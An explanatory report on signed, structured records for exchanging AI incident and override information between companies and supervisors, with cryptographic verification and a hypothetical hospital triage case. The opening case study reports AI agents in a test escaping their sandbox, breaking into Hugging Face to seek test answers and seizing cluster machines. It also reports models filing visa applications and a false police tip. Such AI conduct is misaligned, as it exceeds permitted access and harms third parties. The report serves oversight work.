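# Governance event records: sharing attested AI incidents between institutions without exposing models or personal data

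## What a governance event record is and why institutions would exchange them

A governance event record is a signed, structured statement that something happened in the oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The event may be an incident in which the system caused harm, a decision about how people may use it, a human override of something it proposed, or its suspension. Companies could send these records to one another, bodies that pool incident data, and public authorities. The receiver could then check who made the statement and when, without getting the model, the text people typed into it, or anyone's personal data. The formats proposed for AI are mostly drafts by single authors or small groups, with little or no reported use. People still share news of AI incidents mainly through blog posts, direct messages and long reports, as they did in July 2026.

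### The Hugging Face break-in

That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that take many steps on their own towards a goal, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents reached the public internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, a server from which they were supposed to fetch software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. For a week afterwards, neither company knew everything that had happened. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

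| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced an alert to the test and saw agents passing messages through Artifactory; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | – |
| 5–6 July | Found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory; rebuilt it and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw | – |
| Week of 13 July | – | Detected an intrusion; announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system was behind it, model unknown |
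| 17 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | – |
| 19 July | Traced a new alert to the test; saw no link to Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | Found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account; asked Hugging Face to replace them | Had already replaced two of them; had also come across OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same outside account |
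| 21 July | Announced that its models had caused the intrusion | – |

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, knew how the intruder got in, and had a list of the credentials the intruder had touched. It could only guess whether the model responsible was a hosted one with its safeguards broken or one that anyone can download. OpenAI had information about the cause but did not know where its agents had been. Three matching details (the credentials, the hostname and the storage account) connected the two investigations by luck. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI made the connection only when it got in touch about the exposed credentials.

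Exchanging records would probably have changed little for Hugging Face. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its forensic work before the two teams connected. OpenAI had more to gain. If Hugging Face had already spotted the hostname by 16 July and had shared it in a form that other companies' software could search, OpenAI might have recognised its own server two or three days sooner. OpenAI's agents were still active on 19 July, when they gained full control of machines inside its own research cluster.

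No record format would have prevented the earlier lapse, because the information did not get through even within OpenAI. Its responders saw the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped its significance on 5 and 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July.

### What the receiver wants and what the sender protects

Both companies also had good reasons to withhold information. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log. It then ran an open model on its own machines, which it noted also kept attacker data and credentials inside its environment. OpenAI did not name the research model that drove most of the intrusion, and it identified the service where the agents had stored their files only as "Organization 1".

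Outsiders who want proof under such conditions have to investigate on site. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but the reviewers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also limited their task to the events of 7 to 13 July. Such an investigation provides much better evidence than a company's word, but this one took until 26 August, five weeks after the public announcement, and few companies could host one for every incident.

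The receiver wants proof and detail, while the sender must protect its model, its security, its legal position and the people in its data. This conflict grows as reports become more candid. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The same details could help an engineer elsewhere prevent another failure and help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case.

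There is demand for a trusted way to share incidents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should work on. Trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects opinions and does not show that sharing works, and several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security.

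### The record and its neighbours

A governance event record is meant to let an institution attest to an event without disclosing all the details. The sender shares a short statement, keeps the sensitive material, and can disclose chosen parts of it later. Each record covers a single event and lists the time, the system and the type of event in fixed fields that software can compare. The record is also attested, which means that an identified party has signed it and vouches for it. Attestation does not guarantee that the statement is true, since a hospital can sign a record that contains a wrong number.

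The term "governance event record" has no settled meaning. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, uses it for an entry in an organisation's register of its AI systems. The work is an individual Internet-Draft of August 2026, a proposal posted by one author with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard and has no reported use. Reilly lists ten types of event, including the registration of a system, a revision, an evaluation, an incident, a suspension and the system's return to service. The list does not include overrides by people such as nurses or loan officers. The IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026), an Internet-Draft from January also with no reported use, describes a related idea called "decision trails", meaning evidence of what an automated system decided, when, and from which inputs. This report uses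 "governance event record" more broadly than Reilly does, to include overrides and other human decisions, and applies it mainly to records that pass from one organisation to another.

A governance event record contains less than a raw log. A raw log, like Hugging Face's 17,000 events, records everything a system did and may contain working credentials, attack commands or patients' names. Reilly's draft excludes all of this. It bars prompts, outputs and personal data from the record, and Reilly states that the register is "not a request log".

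A narrative incident report explains in prose what happened and why. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the outside reviewers' is 91, by Fortune's count. Engineers need that much detail to learn from a failure, but prose is slow to compare, and accounts can differ on small facts. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, lists the company's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. A signed record would have a separate field for that date.

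Public incident databases collect cases for anyone to read, often from news coverage, and the company concerned need not have signed anything. A governance event record comes from a party accountable for it and goes to receivers that the party chooses or the law names. The record can refer to a longer document, such as a log or report, by carrying a cryptographic fingerprint that identifies the document's exact contents without including them.

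### Three directions of exchange

A company can send records to another company or to a supervisor, meaning a public authority with power to oversee an organisation. Supervisors can also send records to each other. The law requires companies to report some events to a supervisor, and they report others voluntarily. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned of it in early October and complained about the delay. A supervisor therefore needs the record to show when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when the company told someone. It also needs to know who is responsible and how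 serious the harm was, and it needs assurance that the company cannot quietly change its account once questions begin.

A company that receives a record from another company may be the supplier of the system, a customer of the same supplier, or a competitor that takes part in an exchange (a body that collects records from several organisations, analyses them and passes on the lessons). It wants to know whether the same thing is happening on its own machines. To find out, it quickly needs the model version, the pattern of the failure and any traces it can search for, but it has little use for names or for knowing who was to blame.

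Exchange between supervisors matters because a supplier may sell one model to hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries. The American arrangements that Hoefer describes cover exchange from developers to federal agencies, but do not specify how an agency would pass a record on. A second authority would have to know which company first made the statement, and whether the first authority had checked it or only forwarded it. Two signatures would establish this, the company's on the original and the authority's on whatever it added. The second authority would also need the legal limits on the record's use, and a way to detect that it already had a record of the same event from another source.

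### A hospital suspends its triage assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI triage assistant that reads a patient's notes and advises nurses on what to do next. After the supplier updates the model, the assistant begins to advise unsafe discharges. In one week, nurses override it in 14 of 900 cases (about 1.6 per cent) and keep patients it would have sent home. The hospital suspends the assistant and must tell the supplier, the supervisor and other hospitals.

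The supplier wants to see the 14 cases so that it can reproduce the fault, but they are patients' records. The supervisor wants to know who suspended the assistant, when and on what grounds. Other hospitals need the version number and a warning the same day. The hospital has to protect the privacy of its patients and nurses, and anyone who knows the rota might work out which nurse overrode what. Its contract may also forbid it to describe the supplier's model. It does not yet know whether the other 886 cases include a bad discharge that nobody caught, so it cannot say whether it is reporting an incident or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

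### Hashes, signatures, registers and Merkle trees

Four tools from cryptography let the hospital prove something about its records without handing everything over. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, the default in Reilly's draft, always produces a 64-character fingerprint. The fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the "h" changes the beginning to 185f8db3. Nobody can calculate the word from its fingerprint, but anyone can guess words and test them, which is a risk for names and small numbers because they are easier to guess. Credentials of the kind the agents stole are usually long random strings that are hard to guess. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have compared hashes of the credentials they had found, and equal hashes would have revealed a match without either company showing a credential to the other.

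A digital signature links data to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. Suppose the hospital uses its private key to sign the statement that nurses overrode the assistant in 14 of 900 cases. The supplier checks the signature with the hospital's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed 14 to 4 on the way. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this statement, but not that the nurses counted correctly.

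Signatures alone do not stop the hospital from signing a second, milder version next month and discarding the first. A hash-linked register makes that harder. It is a list to which the hospital can only add, and each entry contains the hash of the one before:

hash of entry 3 = H(number 3, hash of entry 2, record 3)

where H is the hash function. Say that entry 1 records the model update, entry 2 the overrides and entry 3 the suspension. If the hospital later softens entry 2, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one inside entry 3. The hospital could of course recompute entry 3 and everything after it. The defence is a witness, an independent party that signs or stores the latest hash, against which the new chain would fail. Under Reilly's draft, whoever runs the register must publish its latest hash at least daily, and immediately after an entry that reports an incident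 or a suspension. Reilly does not oversell this: registers cannot catch a determined liar, but "they can make the lie fixed in time and attributable".

A Merkle tree lets someone prove that one item belongs to a set without showing the other items. Suppose the hospital has four records, A, B, C and D. It hashes each record, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D. Finally, it hashes those two results together to get the root, which it gives to the supervisor. To show only record C later, the hospital sends C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The supervisor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and combines that with the joint hash of A and B. If the final result matches the root, C was in the set when the hospital gave the supervisor the root, and the supervisor has not seen the other three records. Doubling the set adds only one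 hash to the proof, so ten hashes are enough for 1,000 records and twenty for a million. Reilly's draft uses the same method within a single record, with one leaf of the tree for each field, so the hospital could show the supervisor the time of the suspension without revealing the other fields.

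## What the record says about incidents, decisions and overrides

Signatures and hashes protect whatever a record contains, but the hospital still has to decide what to record about the week its nurses overrode the triage assistant 14 times. It would record different things under each of three proposed formats. Reilly's draft covers events over a system's lifetime, a protocol called AIREP follows one order from the decision to its result, and the Decision Event Schema describes a single decision and any override of it. Each format has one author, and none has any reported use in a working organisation.

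### Events in the life of a system

Reilly's draft is in its first version and expires on 17 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Seven of its ten event types cover an AI system from registration to decommissioning. Two deal with personal data (someone's request about their data, and the erasure of a field), and the last is a periodic signed claim about which systems the register covers. An incident is any event with an "actual or suspected adverse effect" on people, data or the organisation. Its record must state the kind and scale of the effect without identifying the people affected. In Reilly's worked example, a company's support assistant shows draft replies to the wrong customer for four hours, and the company adds an incident record and then a suspension record.

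The list leaves out decisions as well as overrides. A suspension implies a decision, but the draft has no field for who made it or why. Others could propose an override type, since the list is open to additions, but two of Reilly's rules would leave such a record almost empty. One bans outputs and even their hashes, so the record could not include what the assistant had proposed. The other forbids the register from linking AI use to an identifiable employee, which rules out even a pseudonym if colleagues could guess which nurse it refers to. Reilly worries that an inventory of AI systems could gradually become a log of which employees used which system and when. This is reasonable, because a full set of override records also shows how each nurse works.

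The drawback is that the register can show the hospital's suspension of its assistant but not the 14 decisions that led to it. The hospital could put the total, 14 of 900, into an incident record and keep the individual overrides in its own log.

### From an order to its result

"The hospital suspended the assistant" can mean that a director decided to suspend it, that a technician sent the command, that the software stopped, or that nurses no longer saw its advice. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) gives each of these stages its own kind of record. Abak, an independent researcher, calls the protocol experimental and released a beta version in September 2026.

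| Record | What it reports | Possible values | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The order given about one input, and the policy behind it | Release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a human, kill | Whether the order went out |
| Control | The passage of the order, from the sender's side or the receiver's | Dispatched, received, delivery failed | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Execution | What the system that received the order did | Executed, failed, suppressed | Whether the action worked |
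| Effect | The state that someone observed afterwards | Observed by the same system, by an independent party, or unknown | Whether the decision was right |

The Control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action carried out. If the hospital ordered a stop on all wards and the software stopped on only one, the two hashes differ. A program checks the records and gives one of five results for each question: satisfied, failure, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. If the hospital has a record that the order went out but none that it arrived, the program reports the receipt as missing rather than assuming that delivery succeeded or failed.

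*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers in 2012. The eighth still had a dormant function, which a reused setting switched back on. In about 45 minutes, the system made more than four million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. A record of the decision to install the code would have been the same whether the code reached seven servers or all eight. If Knight had sent a separate order to each server and kept AIREP's records, the eighth would have appeared as missing. This is a reconstruction, since Abak did not test the protocol on this case.

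Signing a record does not make it true, so an Effect record is most useful when someone other than the executing system made the observation. The hospital would do better to ask a ward nurse whether the advice has disappeared than to rely on the assistant's own status page. There is also little evidence that different organisations could use the protocol together. Outside developers have built one program that writes AIREP records and another that checks them, but the two support different versions, and nobody has shown that the checker can read the writer's output.

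### One decision at a time

In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026), also an independent researcher, proposes the Decision Event Schema for recording every decision that a system makes. The schema was developed for systems such as fraud checks, which combine a model with fixed rules. It has six groups of fields, shown here with what the hospital might enter.

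| Field group | Contents | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, with their sources and versions | Hashes of the patient's notes and test results |
| Decision logic | The rules or model used, and the final output | Model version 4.3; keep the patient |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that fed into the decision or used it | Laboratory system; discharge desk |
| Decision quality indicators | Confidence, completeness of the data, level of risk | 91 per cent confident; one test result missing |
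| Human override record | Whether a person overrode the system, and how | Yes; a nurse rejected the advice to discharge |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, hash of the previous record | 14:05 on 4 November; record 412 |

Organisations can choose how much to record. A lightweight record takes an estimated 200 to 500 bytes and contains little more than the time, the type of decision, the output and whether an override occurred. A sampled record adds context for decisions above some threshold of risk, and a full record fills all six groups in an estimated 5 to 20 kilobytes. The three tiers matter to a payment network that makes thousands of decisions a second. Storage is not a reason for the hospital to keep less than full records, since 900 of them would take up at most 18 megabytes.

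Records in every tier must state whether someone overrode the system. If so, the record must also include the system's original output, the output that replaced it, the time of the override, the person who made it and the reason.

On the project page for governance-evidence's *Decision Event Schema*, Solozobov re-examines four well-known failures and asks which groups of fields anyone could have filled in at the time. The override record is inadequate in all four cases, for different reasons.

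| Case | Solozobov's verdict on the override record |
|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Impossible to fill, because trading was too fast |
| Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, 2015–2019 | "Epistemically void": a record would have carried no information |
| Fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, 2018 | Captured, because a safety driver was in the car, but insufficient |
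| CrowdStrike's faulty software update, 2024 | Absent by design |

The quality indicators do worse, because nobody could have filled them in for any of the four cases, and the time fields do best. Solozobov designed the schema, chose the cases and scored them, so the exercise is better at showing which fields are weak than at showing that the schema would have helped anyone.

The verdict on Knight Capital also seems too generous to the firm. Staff received 97 automated alerts before the market opened and dealt with none of them, so somebody had time to stop the system, even though nobody could have overridden about 1,500 trades a second one by one. The most useful record would have been that an alert reached a certain role at a certain time and nobody acted. An override record cannot include this because there was no override.

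According to *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), Robodebt treated an assumed income figure as people's actual income. The government later agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts, in a settlement that *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts at about $1.2 billion. An official who checked a debt against the system's figures would have found that they matched, and a log of such checks would have looked like careful oversight. An override record therefore has to show what information the reviewer had, as well as what the reviewer did.

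The schema does not suit AI agents, and it was not designed for generative systems with open-ended outputs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) classes none of the six groups as fillable for agents, because agents split a decision into steps and hand those steps to one another. The schema would have been little use for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### What an override record must hold

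An override is a difference between two decisions, so the record needs both. A supplier can learn which way the assistant errs from "Advised discharge; nurse kept the patient for a doctor", but not from "nurse intervened". The record also needs the type of override. Solozobov's types include approval, along with rejection, modification, escalation and deferral, although approving a proposal is not overriding it in any ordinary sense. A hospital that logged every approval as an override would report 900 overrides in the same week that its neighbour reported 14.

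The person's role and authority come next. If nurses may reject the assistant's advice on their own, a week without overrides suggests that they agreed with it. If they need a doctor's consent, the same week may only mean that no doctor was free. Outsiders need to know the role and what it permits, but not the person's name, which the Decision Event Schema replaces with a pseudonym.

The schema has an optional field for the time between the system's output and the person's action, but not for the time the person had available. A nurse who responds in eight seconds may have had ten minutes to spare or a long queue of patients, and only the second case is a staffing problem. To distinguish them, the hospital would have to add a field, such as the number of patients waiting.

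Finally, the record needs to include the reason for an override. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that screens start-ups for venture capital investors. Anyone who overrides its recommendation must write a justification, which the software stores with the person's identity and the time. A written reason is valuable, but it takes effort. If a nurse can accept advice with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, tired nurses will probably accept more of it. A short list of reason codes reduces that effort. Institutions can also safely share the codes more widely than free text, in which nurses may describe a patient.

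### Why override counts mislead

Suppose a second hospital also reports 14 overrides in 900 cases. In 600 of these, the assistant's advice went straight to the discharge desk at night and no nurse saw it in time to object. In another 200, nurses clicked "accept" within five seconds. The override rate is 1.6% of all cases, 4.7% of the 300 cases that a nurse saw in time, and 14% of the 100 that remain after also excluding the quick acceptances.

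| Cases counted | Number | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 900 | 1.6% |
| Cases in which a nurse could object | 300 | 4.7% |
| Cases in which a nurse took more than five seconds | 100 | 14% |

The last row suggests that nurses rejected one in seven of the recommendations they took the time to look at. A supervisor who saw only the first row would conclude that the assistant was nearly always right.

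The count should exclude cases in which nobody could object. *DealsFlow* can reject a weak application automatically, but it cannot approve an investment without a person. A lack of overrides among its automatic rejections would not indicate whether they were correct.

Approval by habit is harder to remove, because it leaves the same trace as real agreement. Solozobov concedes that the records alone are not enough to tell a substantive review from a ceremonial one. Very short response times are a clue, but the schema keeps response time in the override record, so it has none for a nurse who approves everything. The hospital should therefore also record how long nurses take to approve.

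The override count also doesn't show what the nurses missed. To find out, the hospital has to examine some of the 886 cases they let through, and even a good audit can miss the errors. If 25 of the 886 were bad discharges, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. A drop from 14 overrides to two the following month could mean either that the supplier had fixed the model or that the nurses had stopped challenging its output.

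### Incident forms that do not add up

A supervisor can learn from override records how people responded to a system, and from incident forms what harm followed. Three recent proposals for incident forms differ in what they count. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the content of a compulsory report. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers governments a shared list of questions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online form, developed by researchers at MIT and other institutions, that anyone can use to report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system.

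| | CSET | OECD | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Incidents and near misses | Events that led to harm | Any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm |
| Length | Five broad groups of information, not a closed list | 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory | Six compulsory fields, up to 30 in all |
| What it asks | Type of incident; nature and severity of harm; technical data; who was affected; context | Includes the system's autonomy and, from its developer or user, steps taken to stop or limit the harm | Begins with whether harm has occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material |

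The OECD cut its list from 88 candidate criteria to 29. *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the questions on autonomy and on steps taken. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate what a reporter cannot yet know. This is sensible because the hospital cannot yet vouch for its other 886 cases.

Suppose that three hospitals use the same faulty version of the assistant. In one week, nurses at each hospital reject 14 unsafe discharges that it recommends, and no patient is harmed. Hospital A follows the OECD's definition and reports nothing, because no harm occurred. Hospitals B and C both follow CSET's, but B reports the whole week as one near miss, while C reports 14, one for each patient. An exchange that adds up the reports gets 15, although the assistant made 42 dangerous recommendations. The exchange cannot correct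 the total afterwards, because it cannot tell Hospital A from a hospital where the assistant worked perfectly.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions differ on whether near misses count, and that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Laws with different purposes are unlikely to adopt a single definition, though one would help. It would be easier to record the underlying facts in separate fields: how many recommendations were unsafe, how many unsafe ones staff stopped, and whether harm occurred, did not occur or is still unknown. Readers could then apply both the OECD's definition and CSET's to the same record.

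Merging incident databases may preserve only a few of their fields. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found only six compatible fields in May 2024 data from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. One collection recorded who was harmed and the other recorded the country and sector, so combining them would not produce a table of harmed patients by country.

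Forms also omit the details that help engineers most. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the person had accessed it, yet most forms had a field for the model's name and left the rest to free text. FLARE-AI collects more of these details and produces a file that other software can read. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presented it in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It does not format reports for supervisors, and there is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

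### The hospital's records, field by field

The hospital can describe its week in four linked entries. Entry 1 records the supplier's update, entry 2 the overrides, entry 3 the decision to suspend the assistant, and entry 4 what happened to that decision. The dates and details are invented. "All three" means the supplier, the supervisor and other hospitals.

| Entry and field | Content | Who needs it |
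|---|---|---|
| **1. Update** | | |
| Version | 4.2 replaced by 4.3 | All three |
| Time | 2 November, 06:00 | All three |
| Approved by | Head of clinical systems | Supervisor |
| **2. Overrides** | | |
| Linked to | Entry 1 | All three |
| Period | 2–8 November | All three |
| Cases | 900, all open to a nurse's objection | All three |
| Overrides | 14 rejections of advice to discharge | All three |
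| What the nurses did | Kept all 14 patients for a doctor | Supplier, supervisor |
| Reason code | Advice ignored an abnormal test result | All three |
| Role and authority | Triage nurse; may reject advice alone | Supervisor |
| Time taken | One to nine minutes for overrides; median of 50 seconds for approvals | Supervisor |
| Time available | About ten minutes per patient | Supervisor |
| Harm | None in the 14 cases; unknown in the other 886 | All three |
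| Patients' notes and case numbers | Kept in the hospital's own files | Nobody outside |
| Nurses' pseudonyms, exact times and written reasons | Kept in the hospital's own files | Nobody outside |
| **3. Suspension** | | |
| Linked to | Entries 1 and 2 | All three |
| Pattern first noticed | 9 November, 08:30 | Supervisor |
| Decision | Suspend on all wards, 10:15 | All three |
| Decided by | Medical director | Supervisor |
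| Grounds | Repeated unsafe advice since the update | All three |
| **4. Result of the order** | | |
| Linked to | Entry 3 | Supplier, supervisor |
| Received | By two servers at 10:20 and by the last at 11:05 | Supplier, supervisor |
| Carried out | On all three servers by 11:06 | Supplier, supervisor |
| Effect | No advice visible on any ward at 11:30, as ward staff confirmed | Supervisor |
| Patients exposed after the decision | Six | Supervisor |
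| Server names and addresses | Kept in the hospital's own files | Nobody outside |

Entry 4 records that one server kept giving advice for 50 minutes after the director's decision, and that six patients went through triage with that advice. A record of the decision alone would have left this out. Reilly's event types would fit entries 1 and 3, the Decision Event Schema would fit the 14 individual overrides behind entry 2, and AIREP would fit entry 4. The hospital would therefore have to combine all three formats or devise its own.

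Other hospitals need only the version, the pattern and the suspension to check their own assistants. The supplier wants the patients' notes, but the hospital could instead write notes for an invented patient that lead version 4.3 to give the same bad advice.

The harm field will change as the hospital reviews the other 886 cases. If it finds a patient who should not have gone home, it leaves entry 2 unchanged and adds a fifth entry that refers to entry 2 and changes "unknown" to one case of harm. The near miss then becomes an incident under the OECD's definition as well as CSET's, and anyone who holds the earlier entries can see what the hospital knew when it suspended the assistant.

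## How a receiver checks who made a record and when

Suppose the supplier forwards the hospital's four entries to a foreign supervisor that has never dealt with the hospital. Before it acts on the suspension, the supervisor needs to know that the hospital made the record, that nobody has changed it since, and that the hospital did not write it weeks after the events, once questions had begun. It can check these things only if the hospital prepared the record for checking.

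### Making a record that others can check

The hospital's software first puts the text into a canonical form, a single agreed way to write the same content. Records are usually sent as JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and each program may choose its own spacing and field order. One program may put the 900 cases first and another the 14 overrides, so the same content produces different hashes. AIREP, Abak's experimental protocol, follows a published rule, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields and removes the spacing. It also rejects any record that repeats a field name, because one program might read the first value and another the last.

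Two organisations that describe the same event can compute different hashes for it. Sato (2026) warns in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* that neither may notice, since each record is valid by itself. Sato's proposal requires the second organisation to copy the first one's hash instead of computing its own. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft of August 2026, with no reported use beyond a test at an IETF hackathon.

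Next, the software puts a label for the type of record in front of the text and hashes the two together. The label prevents anyone from passing off a hash made for one purpose as one made for another. An earlier version of Sato's draft did not label the hashes in its Merkle tree, so a forger could in principle substitute the hash of a record for the joint hash of two others, or the reverse. The tree also repeated its last item whenever a level had an odd number of items. Records A, B and C therefore had the same root as A, B, C and C, and three near misses could pass as four. The August version labels the two kinds of hash and no longer repeats the last item.

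The hospital then signs the hash. In AIREP, the two steps look like this:

h = "sha256:" ‖ hex(SHA256("AIREP/0.2/hash/" ‖ t ‖ LF ‖ JCS(B(A))))

s = Ed25519(k, "AIREP/0.2/sig/" ‖ t ‖ LF ‖ "ed25519" ‖ LF ‖ h)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The record |
| t | Its type: decision, control, execution or effect |
| B(A) | The record without its own hash and signature, which do not exist yet |
| JCS | The rule that puts the text into canonical form |
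| LF | A line break |
| ‖ | Joins two pieces of text |
| SHA256 and hex | The hash function, and the notation that turns its result into 64 characters |
| h | The finished hash |
| k | The hospital's private key |
| Ed25519 | The signature method |
| s | The signature |

The receiver's software uses the signature method in its own settings and ignores any method specified in the record, because an attacker could specify a weaker one.

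B(A) includes the hash of the previous record, so the signature also covers the link between the two. The first record has zeros in place of that hash. Links alone do not protect a register from whoever runs it. Sato's draft claims that someone who could forge its signatures still could not repair its chain of hashes. This seems wrong, because the formula for the chain contains no secret, so anyone who has the fields it covers could recompute the hashes.

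The last step therefore needs a witness. An AIREP witness signs a statement of which chain it saw, the number and hash of the newest record, how many records there were, and the time. Reilly's draft divides the work between a timestamp service, which shows that a hash existed by a certain time, and an archive, which keeps the hash where others can find it. Reilly recommends at least two independent services of each kind, since a service that the hospital secretly controls would prove nothing.

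### The receiver's six checks

Reilly's draft sets out six checks in order. They rely on a "register head", which is the latest hash, the number of entries and a time, signed by whoever runs the register.

| Check | What the supervisor does | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | Tests the signature with the hospital's public key | Forgery by someone without the private key |
| 2. Chain | Confirms that each entry contains the hash of the one before and that no number is missing | Silent editing, or removal of an entry from the middle |
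| 3. Inclusion | Confirms that the entry belongs to a register head it already holds | A rebuilt register, or one with its end cut off if the head is recent |
| 4. Anchoring | Confirms that the independent services hold that head or a later one | Backdating, including by someone with a stolen key |
| 5. Opening | Recomputes the salted commitment for each field that the hospital has disclosed | A false value in a disclosed field |
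| 6. Current state | Follows later corrections to the entry | An outdated record presented as current |

The fourth check gives the supervisor only a range of times. Suppose the hospital adds entry 1 on 2 November and the other three on 9 November. The head that the services stored on the evening of 8 November ends at entry 1, and the one they stored the next evening ends at entry 4. The hospital must have added the suspension between those two evenings, but the supervisor must rely on the hospital for the exact time of 10:15. Although the hospital publishes a head immediately after a suspension, it only has to send heads to the timestamp service once a day. If the supplier saves the published head at 10:20, it can confirm a much narrower range than the official services can.

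The same check limits what a thief can do. Suppose someone steals the hospital's key in December and signs a record dated 9 November. The first check succeeds because, under the draft, the receiver uses the key that was valid at the record's stated time, which the thief chose. But the fourth fails because no head from November includes the record.

A register with its latest entries left out can pass all six checks. Suppose entry 5 later reports a case of harm, but the hospital sends the supervisor only the first four entries and the head of 9 November. Everything the supervisor receives will match. To discover entry 5, the supervisor has to get the newest head from the archive. Reilly requires that receivers be able to do this without a password or other credential from whoever runs the register, but none of the six checks includes this step.

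Software that performs the checks must report any failure, and it must not call a record verified if it could not complete the fourth check. Reilly also advises against displaying words such as "compliant" or "safe". Reilly thinks the most likely failure is that people will take a verified register as proof that the system is well governed.

### Three levels of assurance

AIREP grades a record instead of passing or failing it.

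| Level | What the receiver has established | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The record has the right structure and its hash matches its contents | Who wrote it, since anyone can invent a whole chain that is consistent |
| Authenticated | The signature belongs to a key that the receiver accepts as the hospital's and has not marked as revoked | Whether the register has since grown, or has lost its end |
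| Witnessed | An independent witness has recently signed the head of the chain, and nothing up to that head is missing | Whether the witness is honest, and whether the hospital's records are true and complete |

For the highest level, the witness must have a different identity and a different key from the hospital, and must count as independent under the receiver's own policy. Different keys are not enough, because one organisation can hold several.

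If the supplier cannot find out whether the hospital's key has been revoked, the record stays at Core and the software reports which check is missing. AIREP distinguishes a missing check from a failed check, such as one that finds a wrong signature.

AIREP's grades suit urgent warnings better than Reilly's stricter rule. Under Reilly's draft, other hospitals could not call the warning about version 4.3 verified until the hospital had sent its head to the outside services, which may not happen until that evening. With AIREP, they could switch off their own assistants based on an Authenticated record, while a supervisor considering a penalty waits for a Witnessed one.

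### One register, two histories

Suppose the hospital keeps two versions of entry 2, one with 14 overrides for the supervisor and one with four for the supplier. Each version has a valid signature and its own unbroken chain, so neither receiver notices anything wrong. The timestamp service does not help, because it will stamp the heads of both chains. Computer scientists call this a split view.

The supervisor and the supplier can expose conflicting histories by comparing heads. If they hold different hashes for entry 4, both signed by the hospital, they have proof, which anyone can check, that the hospital signed two histories. They must compare heads for the same entry, since the head of a properly kept register also changes when an entry is added. *VCT* (2026) describes a system for keeping verifiable records of conversations with AI models, in which a user's devices compare their latest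 signed hashes. The system suspends the conversations during the comparison so that nothing changes.

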